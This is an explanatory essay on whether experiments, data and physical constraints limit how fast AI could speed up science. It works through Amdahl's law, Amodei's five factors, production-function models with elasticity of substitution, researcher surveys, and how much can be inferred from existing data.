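# Experiments, data and the physical world as limits on how fast AI can advance science and technology

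## What it means for experiments to limit the speed of discovery

Research in the natural sciences and engineering combines thinking with testing. Researchers work out what might be true and how to find out, and then they grow the cells, fire the engine, collide the particles or give patients the drug. AI systems may come to do the thinking, or cognitive labour, better and faster than any human researcher. The tests would still take time, and people disagree widely about how much that would hold science back. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made an early sceptical case in *Thinkism* (2008). He argued that nobody will learn how a cell ages by reading and contemplating everything already published, because most of the data needed do not exist yet, and experiments on living organisms take days, months or years to produce them. Other writers expect a fast and clever enough reasoner to find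 ways round most of the waiting.

### The research loop

Suppose a researcher moves a gene from *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that plant biologists study, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. According to Niko McCarty's essay *Levers for Biological Progress*, published by Asimov Press, nobody really knows without trying whether the bacterium will make a working protein from it.

The researcher starts with a hypothesis, such as that the bacterium will make the protein. She designs a test by choosing which version of the gene to order, which loop of DNA will carry it, and how she will detect the protein. At the bench, she copies the DNA until she has enough, pastes it into the loop, and gets the loop into living cells. Each step takes several hours to a day, and the whole procedure, which biologists call cloning, takes up to a week. Then she reads the result. If she detects no protein, she can't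 draw a conclusion yet. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes the physical event, the instrument's measurement of it, the processed data, and the claim that a scientist infers from them. Perhaps the bacterium never read the gene, or it made the protein and broke it down again, or the detection method failed. Each explanation calls for a different next test. This cycle of forming a hypothesis, designing a test, running it, reading the result and choosing the next test is the research loop.

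Latency is the time one experiment takes from start to usable result, here about a week. Throughput is the number of experiments completed per unit of time. A laboratory that clones fifty genes side by side has fifty times the throughput of one that clones a single gene, and exactly the same latency. A serial round is a batch of experiments that nobody can choose until they have read the previous batch. For a single project the three fit together roughly like this:

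project time = number of serial rounds × (latency + thinking time per round)

A hypothetical project with five rounds, each with a latency of seven days and three days of thought, would last 50 days. Instant thought would shorten it to 35. Higher throughput would not shorten any round, but it might reduce the number of rounds, since a researcher who tests fifty variants at once may find the answer sooner. If two rounds were enough and thought were still instant, the project would take 14 days.

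Biology causes much of the delay in this example. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, and human cells about once a day. Growing a million cells from one takes twenty doublings, which is a bit under seven hours for the bacterium and nearly three weeks for the human cells. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) points out that research also stalls while waiting for someone to analyse results, design the next experiment or coordinate equipment at several sites. AI could remove much of that waiting, though the cells would grow no faster. The hundredfold acceleration the paper hopes for is a projection, not a measurement.

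### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl made an argument about computers that applies to any job with a fast part and a slow part. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book warning against the building of superhuman AI, explain the same point with a shopping trip in one of the book's online supplements, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* Someone spends three hours buying groceries, two of them on horseback between home and the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the two hours to twelve minutes. Picking out the groceries still takes an hour, so the trip now lasts 1.2 hours and the speed-up is 3 / 1.2 = 2.5. In general:

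speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is the factor by which that part gets faster. For the shopping trip, p is 2/3 and s is 10. As s grows without limit, the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 3 here, because even instant travel leaves the hour in the shop.

In research, faster thinking plays the part of the car, and waiting for results is the hour in the shop. The formula then gives these speed-ups for a whole project:

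| Share of project time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Once thinking is fast, the speed of discovery depends almost entirely on the share of research time spent waiting for experiments. That share differs between fields and is hard to measure, partly because researchers think while they wait.

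Amdahl's formula also assumes that the size of the job is fixed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the formula to work that people share with AI agents, mentions John Gustafson's 1988 counterpoint that extra workers can take on more jobs in the same time instead of finishing one job sooner. A thousand AI researchers might barely shorten one cancer project but could still run a thousand projects side by side if there were enough laboratories.

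And the formula assumes that the slow part stays as slow as it was. If better thinking also cuts the waiting by some factor k, the limit rises from 1/(1 − p) to k/(1 − p). For a project that is half thinking and half waiting, a fivefold cut in waiting moves the limit from 2 to 10. Much of the argument over AI and experiments is really an argument about how large k can get. (Economists treat a related question with production functions, formulas that relate output to the inputs that produce it.)

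### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who call experiments a bottleneck may mean an absolute limit, beyond which more intelligence adds nothing. Kelly comes close to this view when he writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. But he also expects AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, so the limit he describes applies to particular questions at a particular time.

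A more modest claim is that experiments slow progress by some factor, so that AI speeds up research, but by much less than its speed of thought would suggest. Most working biologists who comment on the matter seem to hold a view like this. Martin Borch Jensen, who runs the science at a biotechnology company, told Transformer in *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (August 2026) that AI will hit a bottleneck on "questions that require us to generate data that we can't scale". AI might still move quickly on plenty of other questions.

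It is also possible that experiments slow progress only until AI builds better instruments. Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued this in response to Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. One could not see how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks would remain unavoidable even with far more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever devoted to a topic. Another suggested that humanlike robots alone would make physical experiments at least ten times faster than relying on people. Neither offered measurements. There are small precedents for speeding up experiments, however. McCarty notes that *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium, doubles every 9.4 minutes, less than half the time *E. coli* needs, so switching organisms could shorten any experiment that has to wait for bacteria to grow.

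People often cite evidence for one of these claims in support of another. Human cells divide once a day, which is good evidence for a slowing factor in experiments that use them, but not for a ceiling, since a different experiment might answer the same question. Similarly, a history of better instruments shows that people can shorten waits, but not how long the next instrument will take to build. Building it involves its own research loop, including failed prototypes.

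### Amodei's five factors

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, is probably the best-known attempt to say how much AI could accelerate science. Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist. The essay assumes "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run. Amodei then lists five factors that would still hold such a system back.

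The first limit on his list is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware run at their own pace, and experiments often have to run one after another. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only about ten days. The fourth is constraints from humans, which include laws, clinical trial requirements and people's habits. The fifth is physical laws, such as the speed of light or the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information.

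Several of these constraints are severe in the short run but ease over time. A clever enough researcher might invent a cell-culture method that replaces an animal experiment, or find a way to build the bigger accelerator faster. So Amodei expects bottlenecks to limit intelligence heavily at first and less later, as it finds ways around more of them, though some will always remain.

He guesses that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that more than half of progress in biology comes from a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, and that most of these are new tools for measuring or altering living things. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on lengthy searching. They are also often made later than they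 could have been. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general method of editing genes. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel.

Amodei offers these impressions as guesses. The CRISPR case suggests that ideas were scarcer than laboratory time, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is, because a cleverer biologist in 1990 would have had many promising leads, most of them wrong, and would have had to test them to find out which were right.

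The distinction between throughput and serial rounds helps explain Amodei's figures. By Amdahl's formula, a fixed body of work can speed up tenfold only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of research time today, or if the waiting shrinks too. Amodei reaches a tenfold speed-up largely through parallel work, and he also relies on better hypotheses and designs. He is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. Both mean progress at a hundred times the normal rate or more, but one year has room for only a few rounds of animal experiments and instrument building, however many projects run at once. He accepts a minimum number of serial rounds because, he writes, experiments have a latency and researchers must repeat them some "irreducible" number of times to learn what they cannot deduce.

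The prediction is hard to test so far because the 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists. Transformer reported in August 2026 that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market, and quoted Amodei's admission that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. McCarty objects to the prediction because he thinks that many of the present bottlenecks in biology are biophysical, and that biologists need faster experiments and better measurements before powerful AI could be most useful there.

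### Yudkowsky and Soares on ways around slow tests

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that even a civilisation of brilliant, fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. Their argument is that thinking trades off against testing, so the grocery trip exaggerates the problem. They list six ways in which more thought can help:

- A reasoner may notice that earlier observations already contain the answer, which removes the test altogether.
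- It may find a different test that is about as reliable and faster. This lowers latency.
- It may run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel and combine them.
- It may run many complicated tests at once and accept tangled data, because untangling them costs a fast thinker little. That saves serial rounds at the price of a harder reading step.
- It may build devices that do the experiments faster. Their example is to order a single bacterium with the genetic code for every drug of interest, instead of ordering the drugs one by one.
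- It may take its ten best guesses and design something that works whichever of them is true, and so skip the tests.

Some of these are ordinary good practice, and some, such as a bacterium controlled by radio, are speculation. Combining unreliable tests can give a reliable result if their errors are independent. For example, if each test is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of 25 tests is right about 98% of the time. But if all 25 share a flaw, such as using mice when the drug behaves differently in people, the majority vote has the same flaw, and repeating the tests does not help.

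Most of the list concerns two steps of the loop, designing experiments and reading their results. Amodei takes a certain number of serial rounds as given, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a good enough reasoner to need far fewer rounds because it would learn so much from each result, or from old results. They cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little data, and the Human Genome Project, whose scientists kept working on their own bottlenecks and finished early.

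Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Programmers can test a change in seconds, so they constantly try things and fix what breaks. A failed probe is a disaster, so its engineers think for a long time beforehand, pack in as many experiments as they can, and fit general-purpose instruments that they can later command from Earth. People evidently do replace some testing with thought when they can't test freely. But probe designers can rely on well-established theories of orbits, heat and radio, and on components already tested on the ground. McCarty's researcher has nothing comparable for a plant gene in a bacterium. How well the comparison applies to biology depends on whether a better reasoner could build such a theory from existing data or would first need many new experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude only that the constraint is "likely to be a lot weaker" than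 it seems, and they don't estimate how much weaker.

### Experiments on matter and experiments on computers

Some experiments run entirely on a computer. To test a new training method, for example, an AI researcher can train a small model with it and score the result. The latency depends on the chips and the size of the run, more money buys more throughput, and an exact copy of the experiment takes no extra setup. Formal proofs in mathematics are easier still to test, because a program such as Lean can check them automatically. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up formal and theoretical fields first, and other fields at different rates depending on how well they can remove the bottleneck of checking results.

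Amdahl's law applies here as well. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei estimated that AI coding models were speeding up his company's work by 15 to 20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, although AI already wrote most of the code. He cited Amdahl's law and said the gain would keep growing as Anthropic removed other bottlenecks. Patel had already brought up a study in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI but got less done, and Amodei had replied that the productivity gain within Anthropic was unambiguous. Still, the remaining obstacles in this kind of work are mostly computing time, software and human decisions, and more chips or better programs can reduce at least the first two.

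A simulation of a cell or an engine also runs on a computer and can run thousands of times overnight. But its results apply to real cells and engines only as far as it matches them, and researchers establish this through validation, which means checking the simulation against measurements of the real system. Kelly pointed out that those measurements take as long as the real system takes.

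## How thinking and experiment combine in research output

Amdahl's law treats thinking and waiting as separate periods within one project. For a whole field or economy, economists use production functions, which allow one input to replace another to some degree. For example, a chemist can get the same result by thinking more and running fewer reactions, or by using robots to run more reactions and thinking less about each. Estimates of how much AI could speed up research depend heavily on how much one input can replace the other.

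### The idea production function

The usual starting point is an equation for how fast technology improves, which economists call the idea production function:

growth rate of technology = k × Y^λ × A^(−β)

Here Y is research effort, A is the current level of technology and k is a constant. Economists usually measure A as total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If λ is less than 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. This can happen because researchers duplicate one another's work. If β is more than 0, progress gets harder as technology advances, because people tend to find the easiest ideas first.

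*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assumed λ and estimated β from data for 1930 to 2015. With these values, if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to keep growing by 40% a year, because ideas keep getting harder to find. After ten years, it would be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 620 times today's effort.

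### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more than this. Writing in early 2025, they estimated that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, against 4% for human researchers. Once AI systems together matched all human researchers, total effort would grow at roughly the AI rate. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer make training runs bigger and AI does not speed up its own development. Effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over a decade, which they calculate would produce as much progress as more than 300 years at the usual pace.

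So far Y is pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs hands and equipment, so they split it into cognitive labour C and physical labour and equipment P:

Y = C^0.7 × P^0.3

Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. The exponent 0.7 (γ) comes from US figures on research and development, where about 70% of spending goes on labour. If P stays fixed, a tenfold faster rate now needs 10^(1/(0.7 × 0.75)) times as much cognitive labour, which is about 80 times instead of 21.5. For the whole decade, the requirement rises from 620 times to about 10,000, which a ten-million-fold increase would still easily cover.

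The 0.7 is probably too high, because much of the labour in that 70% is bench or workshop work, which belongs in P. If half of that labour were moved to P, the exponent on C would be 0.35. A tenfold rate would then need about 6,400 times the cognitive labour, and the conservative scenario would fall short of a century of progress in a decade unless P also grew. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could also take over some of the work now counted as non-labour spending, which would raise the exponent again.

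### How much rests on the elasticity of substitution

The form of the equation matters more than the exponent. In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough thought can make up for any shortage of equipment, so a single microscope and unlimited cognitive labour would give unlimited research effort. A more general form, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), does not assume this:

Y = (aC^ρ + (1 − a)P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

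The weight a corresponds to the 0.7. The elasticity σ measures how readily researchers switch between inputs. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to equipment, they use about σ% more of it per unit of equipment. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term containing C shrinks towards zero as C grows, and Y can never exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × P.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not work out these ceilings, but they follow from their own values. With C and P both set to 1 today, a = 0.7, λ = 0.75 and P fixed:

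| σ | Highest possible rate of progress, with unlimited C | C needed for a tenfold rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times today's | never enough |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | never enough |
| 0.7 | 8 times | never enough |
| 0.8 | 37 times | 330 times today's |
| 0.9 | 3,400 times | 120 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | no limit | 80 times |

Progress can reach ten times today's rate only if σ is above about 0.72. These figures also somewhat overstate AI's effect, because they leave out that ideas get harder to find. At σ = 0.8, for example, progress would start at 37 times today's rate and then slow, so ten years would yield about 83 years' worth of progress at today's rate.

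Growth in P would help a great deal. Ten times as much equipment multiplies every ceiling in the table by 5.6, so the 2.5 at σ = 0.5 becomes 14. It therefore matters how quickly robots and new factories could increase P, and it matters more the less thought can replace experiments.

Researchers can easily assume a high σ without meaning to. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing and testing, and warn that a bottleneck at any stage can lower output. But their model multiplies the productivity of the four stages together, so a tenfold improvement in generating ideas raises output tenfold even if testing is as slow as ever. Slow testing therefore limits output much less in their model than the word "bottleneck" suggests.

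MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a less favourable model in a footnote and credit the idea to the economist Phil Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers would first take on the work that is easiest to do in parallel. Eventually there would be almost nothing useful left for extra researchers to do, and progress would have to wait for serial rounds of experiments. In this model, the rate of progress therefore depends on the logarithm of research effort. A small increase in effort today has the same effect as in the earlier equation, but a ten-million-fold increase makes progress only about 13 times faster. Making progress ten times faster takes about 160,000 times the effort, compared with 21.5 times in the earlier equation. The model also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so they concede that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear".

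Where serial rounds are the constraint, even the logarithm may overstate AI's effect. It rises slowly but without limit as researchers are added, whereas extra researchers cannot shorten a fixed number of rounds.

### Fast fields and weak links

MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest fields don't determine the overall rate. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and computational biology might make enough to compensate. They also expect AI to get much more out of scarce equipment, because it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results.

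The averaging argument works if each field produces something valuable by itself. But fields often supply inputs to the same product. A new drug needs a molecule, a way of making it and a clinical trial, and designing molecules a hundred times faster does not give a hundred times as many drugs if trials go on as before. Suppose two fields are equally important and one becomes 100 times as productive. The total rises about 50-fold if their outputs add up, but doesn't quite double if they combine with σ = 0.5.

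Economists call such ingredients weak links. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2019, arguing that bottlenecks may limit the effect of automation on growth, although growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge part of the problem, noting that when a sector becomes very productive, people may spend less on it. This happened with American farming, which now makes up less than 1% of GDP. A field that advances very quickly can therefore come to count for less in the average.

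Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the most that automation can achieve if everything else stays the same:

gain in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of total cost that goes on the automated tasks. The ceilings in the table come from the same formula with s = 0.7, with the result then raised to the power λ. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to the whole economy, supposing that AI does all cognitive work, about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. GDP then rises by only 18% at σ = 0.3, their preferred value, and by 50% at σ = 0.5.

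That calculation holds the list of automated tasks fixed, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which new ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more new ideas. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer sector, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people have to keep doing some essential tasks. The paper is preliminary, and its measure of past automation comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over and when.

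The latest statement of the argument is Charles Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Jones thinks it quite possible that AI will accelerate growth, but expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's blog post about the essay summarizes it in its title, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Jones points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, partly because they must still decide "what hypothesis to test".

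But choosing a hypothesis is cognitive work, so an AI system that reasons better than any human researcher would presumably do that better too, and this weak link would disappear. The argument would then have to rest on the physical links. The history of computers is only indirect evidence about those, because people supplied all the judgement.

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that much of the disagreement between the two groups is about how seriously they take weak links. Some of it, though, is about timing. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to them. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario gives 10 to 13%, depending on the version of their paper.

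### Estimates of σ

Most estimates of σ come from ordinary production, where the inputs are workers and machines. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, cites a range for ρ of −1.2 to −0.15, or a σ of 0.45 to 0.87. One well-known estimate of σ for American manufacturing is 0.7. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's other values, Davidson's range puts the ceiling on the rate of progress between 2 and about 400 times today's rate.

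Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while AI could change it by a factor of millions. They also don't capture the effect of making workers cleverer. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because people redesign production around whatever has become plentiful. Scientists with unlimited cognitive labour might likewise invent methods that need fewer experiments. For AI research, Davidson's best guess is a σ between 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values imply ceilings on the speed-up that he and the AI researchers he has talked to find implausible. Researchers in other fields can make the same check. For example, a biologist who thinks that unlimited cognitive labour in today's laboratories would speed up research fivefold at most is assuming a σ of about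 0.64.

A commenter on Davidson's post raised a different problem. Imagine a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than most. If Bob set both inputs to 1 and applied the formula, he would conclude that no number of geniuses could speed up progress more than about fourfold, which is obviously wrong. The ceiling depends on which input is scarce at the start. Using actual shares of spending as the weights, as Jones and Tonetti do, partly solves this, because labour would take nearly all the spending in Bob's world, making the ceiling much higher.

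In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ directly for AI research. Their evidence is only an analogy for the laboratory sciences, because the scarce input for experiments on AI is computing power. They collected 27 data points, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that extra researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips.

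They then redefined an experiment to reflect the possibility that researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, which have kept growing. Under this definition, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

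Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant.

Still, the choice of unit is a difficulty in other sciences. Biologists can read DNA far more cheaply than they could twenty years ago, but clinical trials have not become much cheaper. Whether experiments appear to be becoming abundant therefore probably depends on whether one counts DNA readings or trials. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) treats the strength of bottlenecks as something to measure separately in each area, from cancer treatments to software, along with the share of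 tasks that AI performs and how well it performs them. That seems more promising than looking for one σ for all of science.

### What researchers report so far

In a survey published in September 2026, Mihai Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT questioned 637 scientists. According to Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

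Codreanu's team recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI. Nearly half said they used AI tools intensively in their research. The answers are also self-reported, and most respondents did not say that their bottleneck had moved downstream. A growing backlog could partly consist of ideas that aren't worth testing, since AI makes it easier to generate mediocre hypotheses as well as good ones.

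Even if the answers are accurate, they do not settle the value of σ, because when thinking gets cheaper and laboratories stay the same, untested ideas pile up whether σ is 0.5 or 1. Data on research spending would be more informative. If σ is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), physical labour and equipment keep the same share of research budgets however cheap thinking becomes, but if σ is below 1, their share rises. A steady rise in that share as AI spreads would be evidence for a ceiling.

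The survey also found that, among scientists who saved time by using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, names how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory calls this change the scarcity inversion in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026). He asks what would limit science if AI did nearly all the scientific work done on computers better and more cheaply than people. He expects four things to become scarce: selecting questions worth pursuing, getting access to experiments and instruments, establishing which claims the evidence supports, and having institutions that can take responsibility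 for decisions.

Some of his evidence comes from mathematics, which needs no physical experiments. A public table lists the largest known networks of a certain kind for 126 combinations of two properties. Its log lists 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, covering 80 of the 126 entries. The log is incomplete for earlier years and does not prove that AI caused the increase, but it suggests how fast a field can move when computers can both propose and check answers. He also describes a system for generating hypotheses that ran for as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it kept adding concepts but got no further from its starting point. A new measurement might then have helped more than another round of reasoning, though a better reasoner might have got further before stalling.

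DeBardeleben raises a serious objection to his own argument. Selecting questions and judging evidence are largely reasoning, so capable AI should make both easier too. He answers that the limit remains wherever a task needs something reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or the authority of a public institution. This seems right, but it narrows his argument considerably, because selecting questions and much of the work of judging evidence no longer count as separate scarcities. The remaining limits are mostly access to the physical world and the authority to act, and access matters only for questions that existing measurements cannot answer.

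## What can be learned from existing data by reasoning alone

Some questions could be answered with data that already exist, but nobody has put the data together. Others need new data, because even the best analysis of existing data cannot settle them. How far AI could get without new experiments depends on how many questions fall into each group, and it is often hard to tell which group a question belongs to.

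### Bayes' rule and evidence that fits both theories

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new data on the odds between two theories:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of the first theory divided by the probability of the second, before the data came in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the first theory is true, divided by their probability if the second is true.

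Suppose McCarty's researcher has found no plant protein in her bacteria. She thinks they are twice as likely to have never read the gene as to have made the protein and then broken it down. She would find no protein under either theory, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 2:1 against breakdown, however long she thinks about the result. She then looks for RNA, the working copy that a cell makes when it reads a gene. Suppose she would detect RNA 90% of the time if the bacteria are reading the gene, and 5% of the time, by mistake, if they aren't. If she detects it, the likelihood ratio is 18 in favour of breakdown, and the odds of breakdown rise from 1:2 to 9:1.

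Philosophers call it underdetermination when several theories fit the evidence equally well. A better reasoner could still help before the researcher runs another experiment. It might notice that making and destroying a protein slows a cell's growth, and that she has already recorded growth. It might also find that another laboratory has published the RNA measurement, or think of a third explanation. The question is evidence-limited only if the likelihood ratio is still close to 1 after such reasoning. Nobody can be certain that reasoning has nothing left to add, so any claim that a question is evidence-limited is somewhat provisional.

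### What simplicity can add

When the data favour neither theory, the choice depends on the prior odds, and most scientists give higher odds to simpler theories. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal from the 1960s, makes this preference exact. It treats each theory as a computer program that outputs the data, and gives the theory a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. A theory whose program is 10 bits shorter than its rival's therefore starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour.

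Reasoning can settle some questions in practice even when the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, meaning that the existing data fit two theories equally well. This works well when one of the theories is contrived. For example, all the evidence so far fits the theory that gravity will reverse next Tuesday, but nobody needs an experiment to dismiss it.

Simplicity is less useful for choosing between serious rival theories. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so changing the language can favour one theory over another by some fixed number of bits. Enough data will outweigh that difference, but underdetermined questions are those for which data are scarce. Simplicity also helps little with questions whose answers depend on accidents of history. The laws of physics are compact, but which proteins in a human cell will bind a given drug depends on billions of years of evolution,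 and the simplest answer is not especially likely to be true.

Particle physics, Amodei's example of a field short of data, has serious rival theories that predict nearly the same data. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the extra particles predicted by a theory called supersymmetry, partly because those particles would make the theory of known particles look less contrived, but it has not found any. At the energies the collider can reach, versions of supersymmetry with heavier particles predict almost the same collisions as theories without them.

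### What Einstein had to work with

General relativity is the usual example of how much can be learned by reasoning from existing data. When Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, he knew that light travels at the same speed for every observer and that objects of different materials fall at the same rate, which Loránd Eötvös had confirmed to about one part in twenty million. He had the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had worked out decades earlier. He also knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves further round each century than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Einstein's theory gave that figure without any adjustable numbers.

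Astronomers had a rival explanation, an unseen planet near the Sun that they called Vulcan. With the right mass and orbit, Vulcan could account for Mercury's shift perfectly, but it could also have accounted for many other shifts. Suppose Vulcan was equally likely to cause any shift from 0 to 100 arcseconds, and astronomers knew the true shift to within one arcsecond. Vulcan then had only a 2% chance of producing a shift in that range, while relativity had to produce one. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 50 in favour of relativity, from old data alone. Astronomers had also looked for Vulcan without finding it.

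The eclipse of May 1919 provided a separate test. Relativity predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, and a Newtonian calculation that treats light as falling gives half that. Photographs from Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson's expeditions favoured the larger figure. Vulcan could not explain the bending, because a small planet would hardly deflect light.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that waiting for the eclipse did not delay any real progress, because Mercury's orbit had already shown that general relativity was correct. They think scientists insist on new observations mainly to guard against hindsight bias and cheating, which a good reasoner would not need to do. They also mention tests that would take less than a day, such as comparing clocks on satellites.

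The date of a measurement makes no difference in Bayes' rule, but a theorist who knows the answer can keep revising a theory until it gives that answer. Einstein used Mercury as a check on his drafts, and a version he tried in 1913 gave only 18 arcseconds. The satellite test would also have needed rockets and atomic clocks, so in 1915 it would have taken much longer than waiting for an eclipse.

Yudkowsky and Soares put the wait at eight years, which fits only if they count from 1911, when Einstein predicted half the correct bending of starlight. He corrected the figure in 1915 without any new measurement of starlight, which is impressive evidence for the power of reasoning. But he was one of the best reasoners in history, and he had still been confidently wrong for four years. He later spent most of his last three decades looking for a theory to unite gravity with electromagnetism, again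 guided largely by mathematical elegance, and failed.

### Relativity from a falling apple

Yudkowsky made a bolder claim in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, people have an average IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker in code at one bit per second. The flickering stops after about four million bits and resumes ten years later. The bits encode frames of a film from another universe, and over the decades people work out that universe's physics from a handful of frames. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one.

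His argument rests on the high theoretical limit on how much can be learned from data. Each additional bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining probability. But twenty well-chosen bits could pick out one theory from a million, and a single video frame has millions of bits.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 that most of those bits are of no use. The first few frames would indeed teach a superintelligence a lot, such as that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple's acceleration is constant. After 2,000 frames, though, the next one adds almost nothing. A camera with its lens cap on records plenty of bits too.

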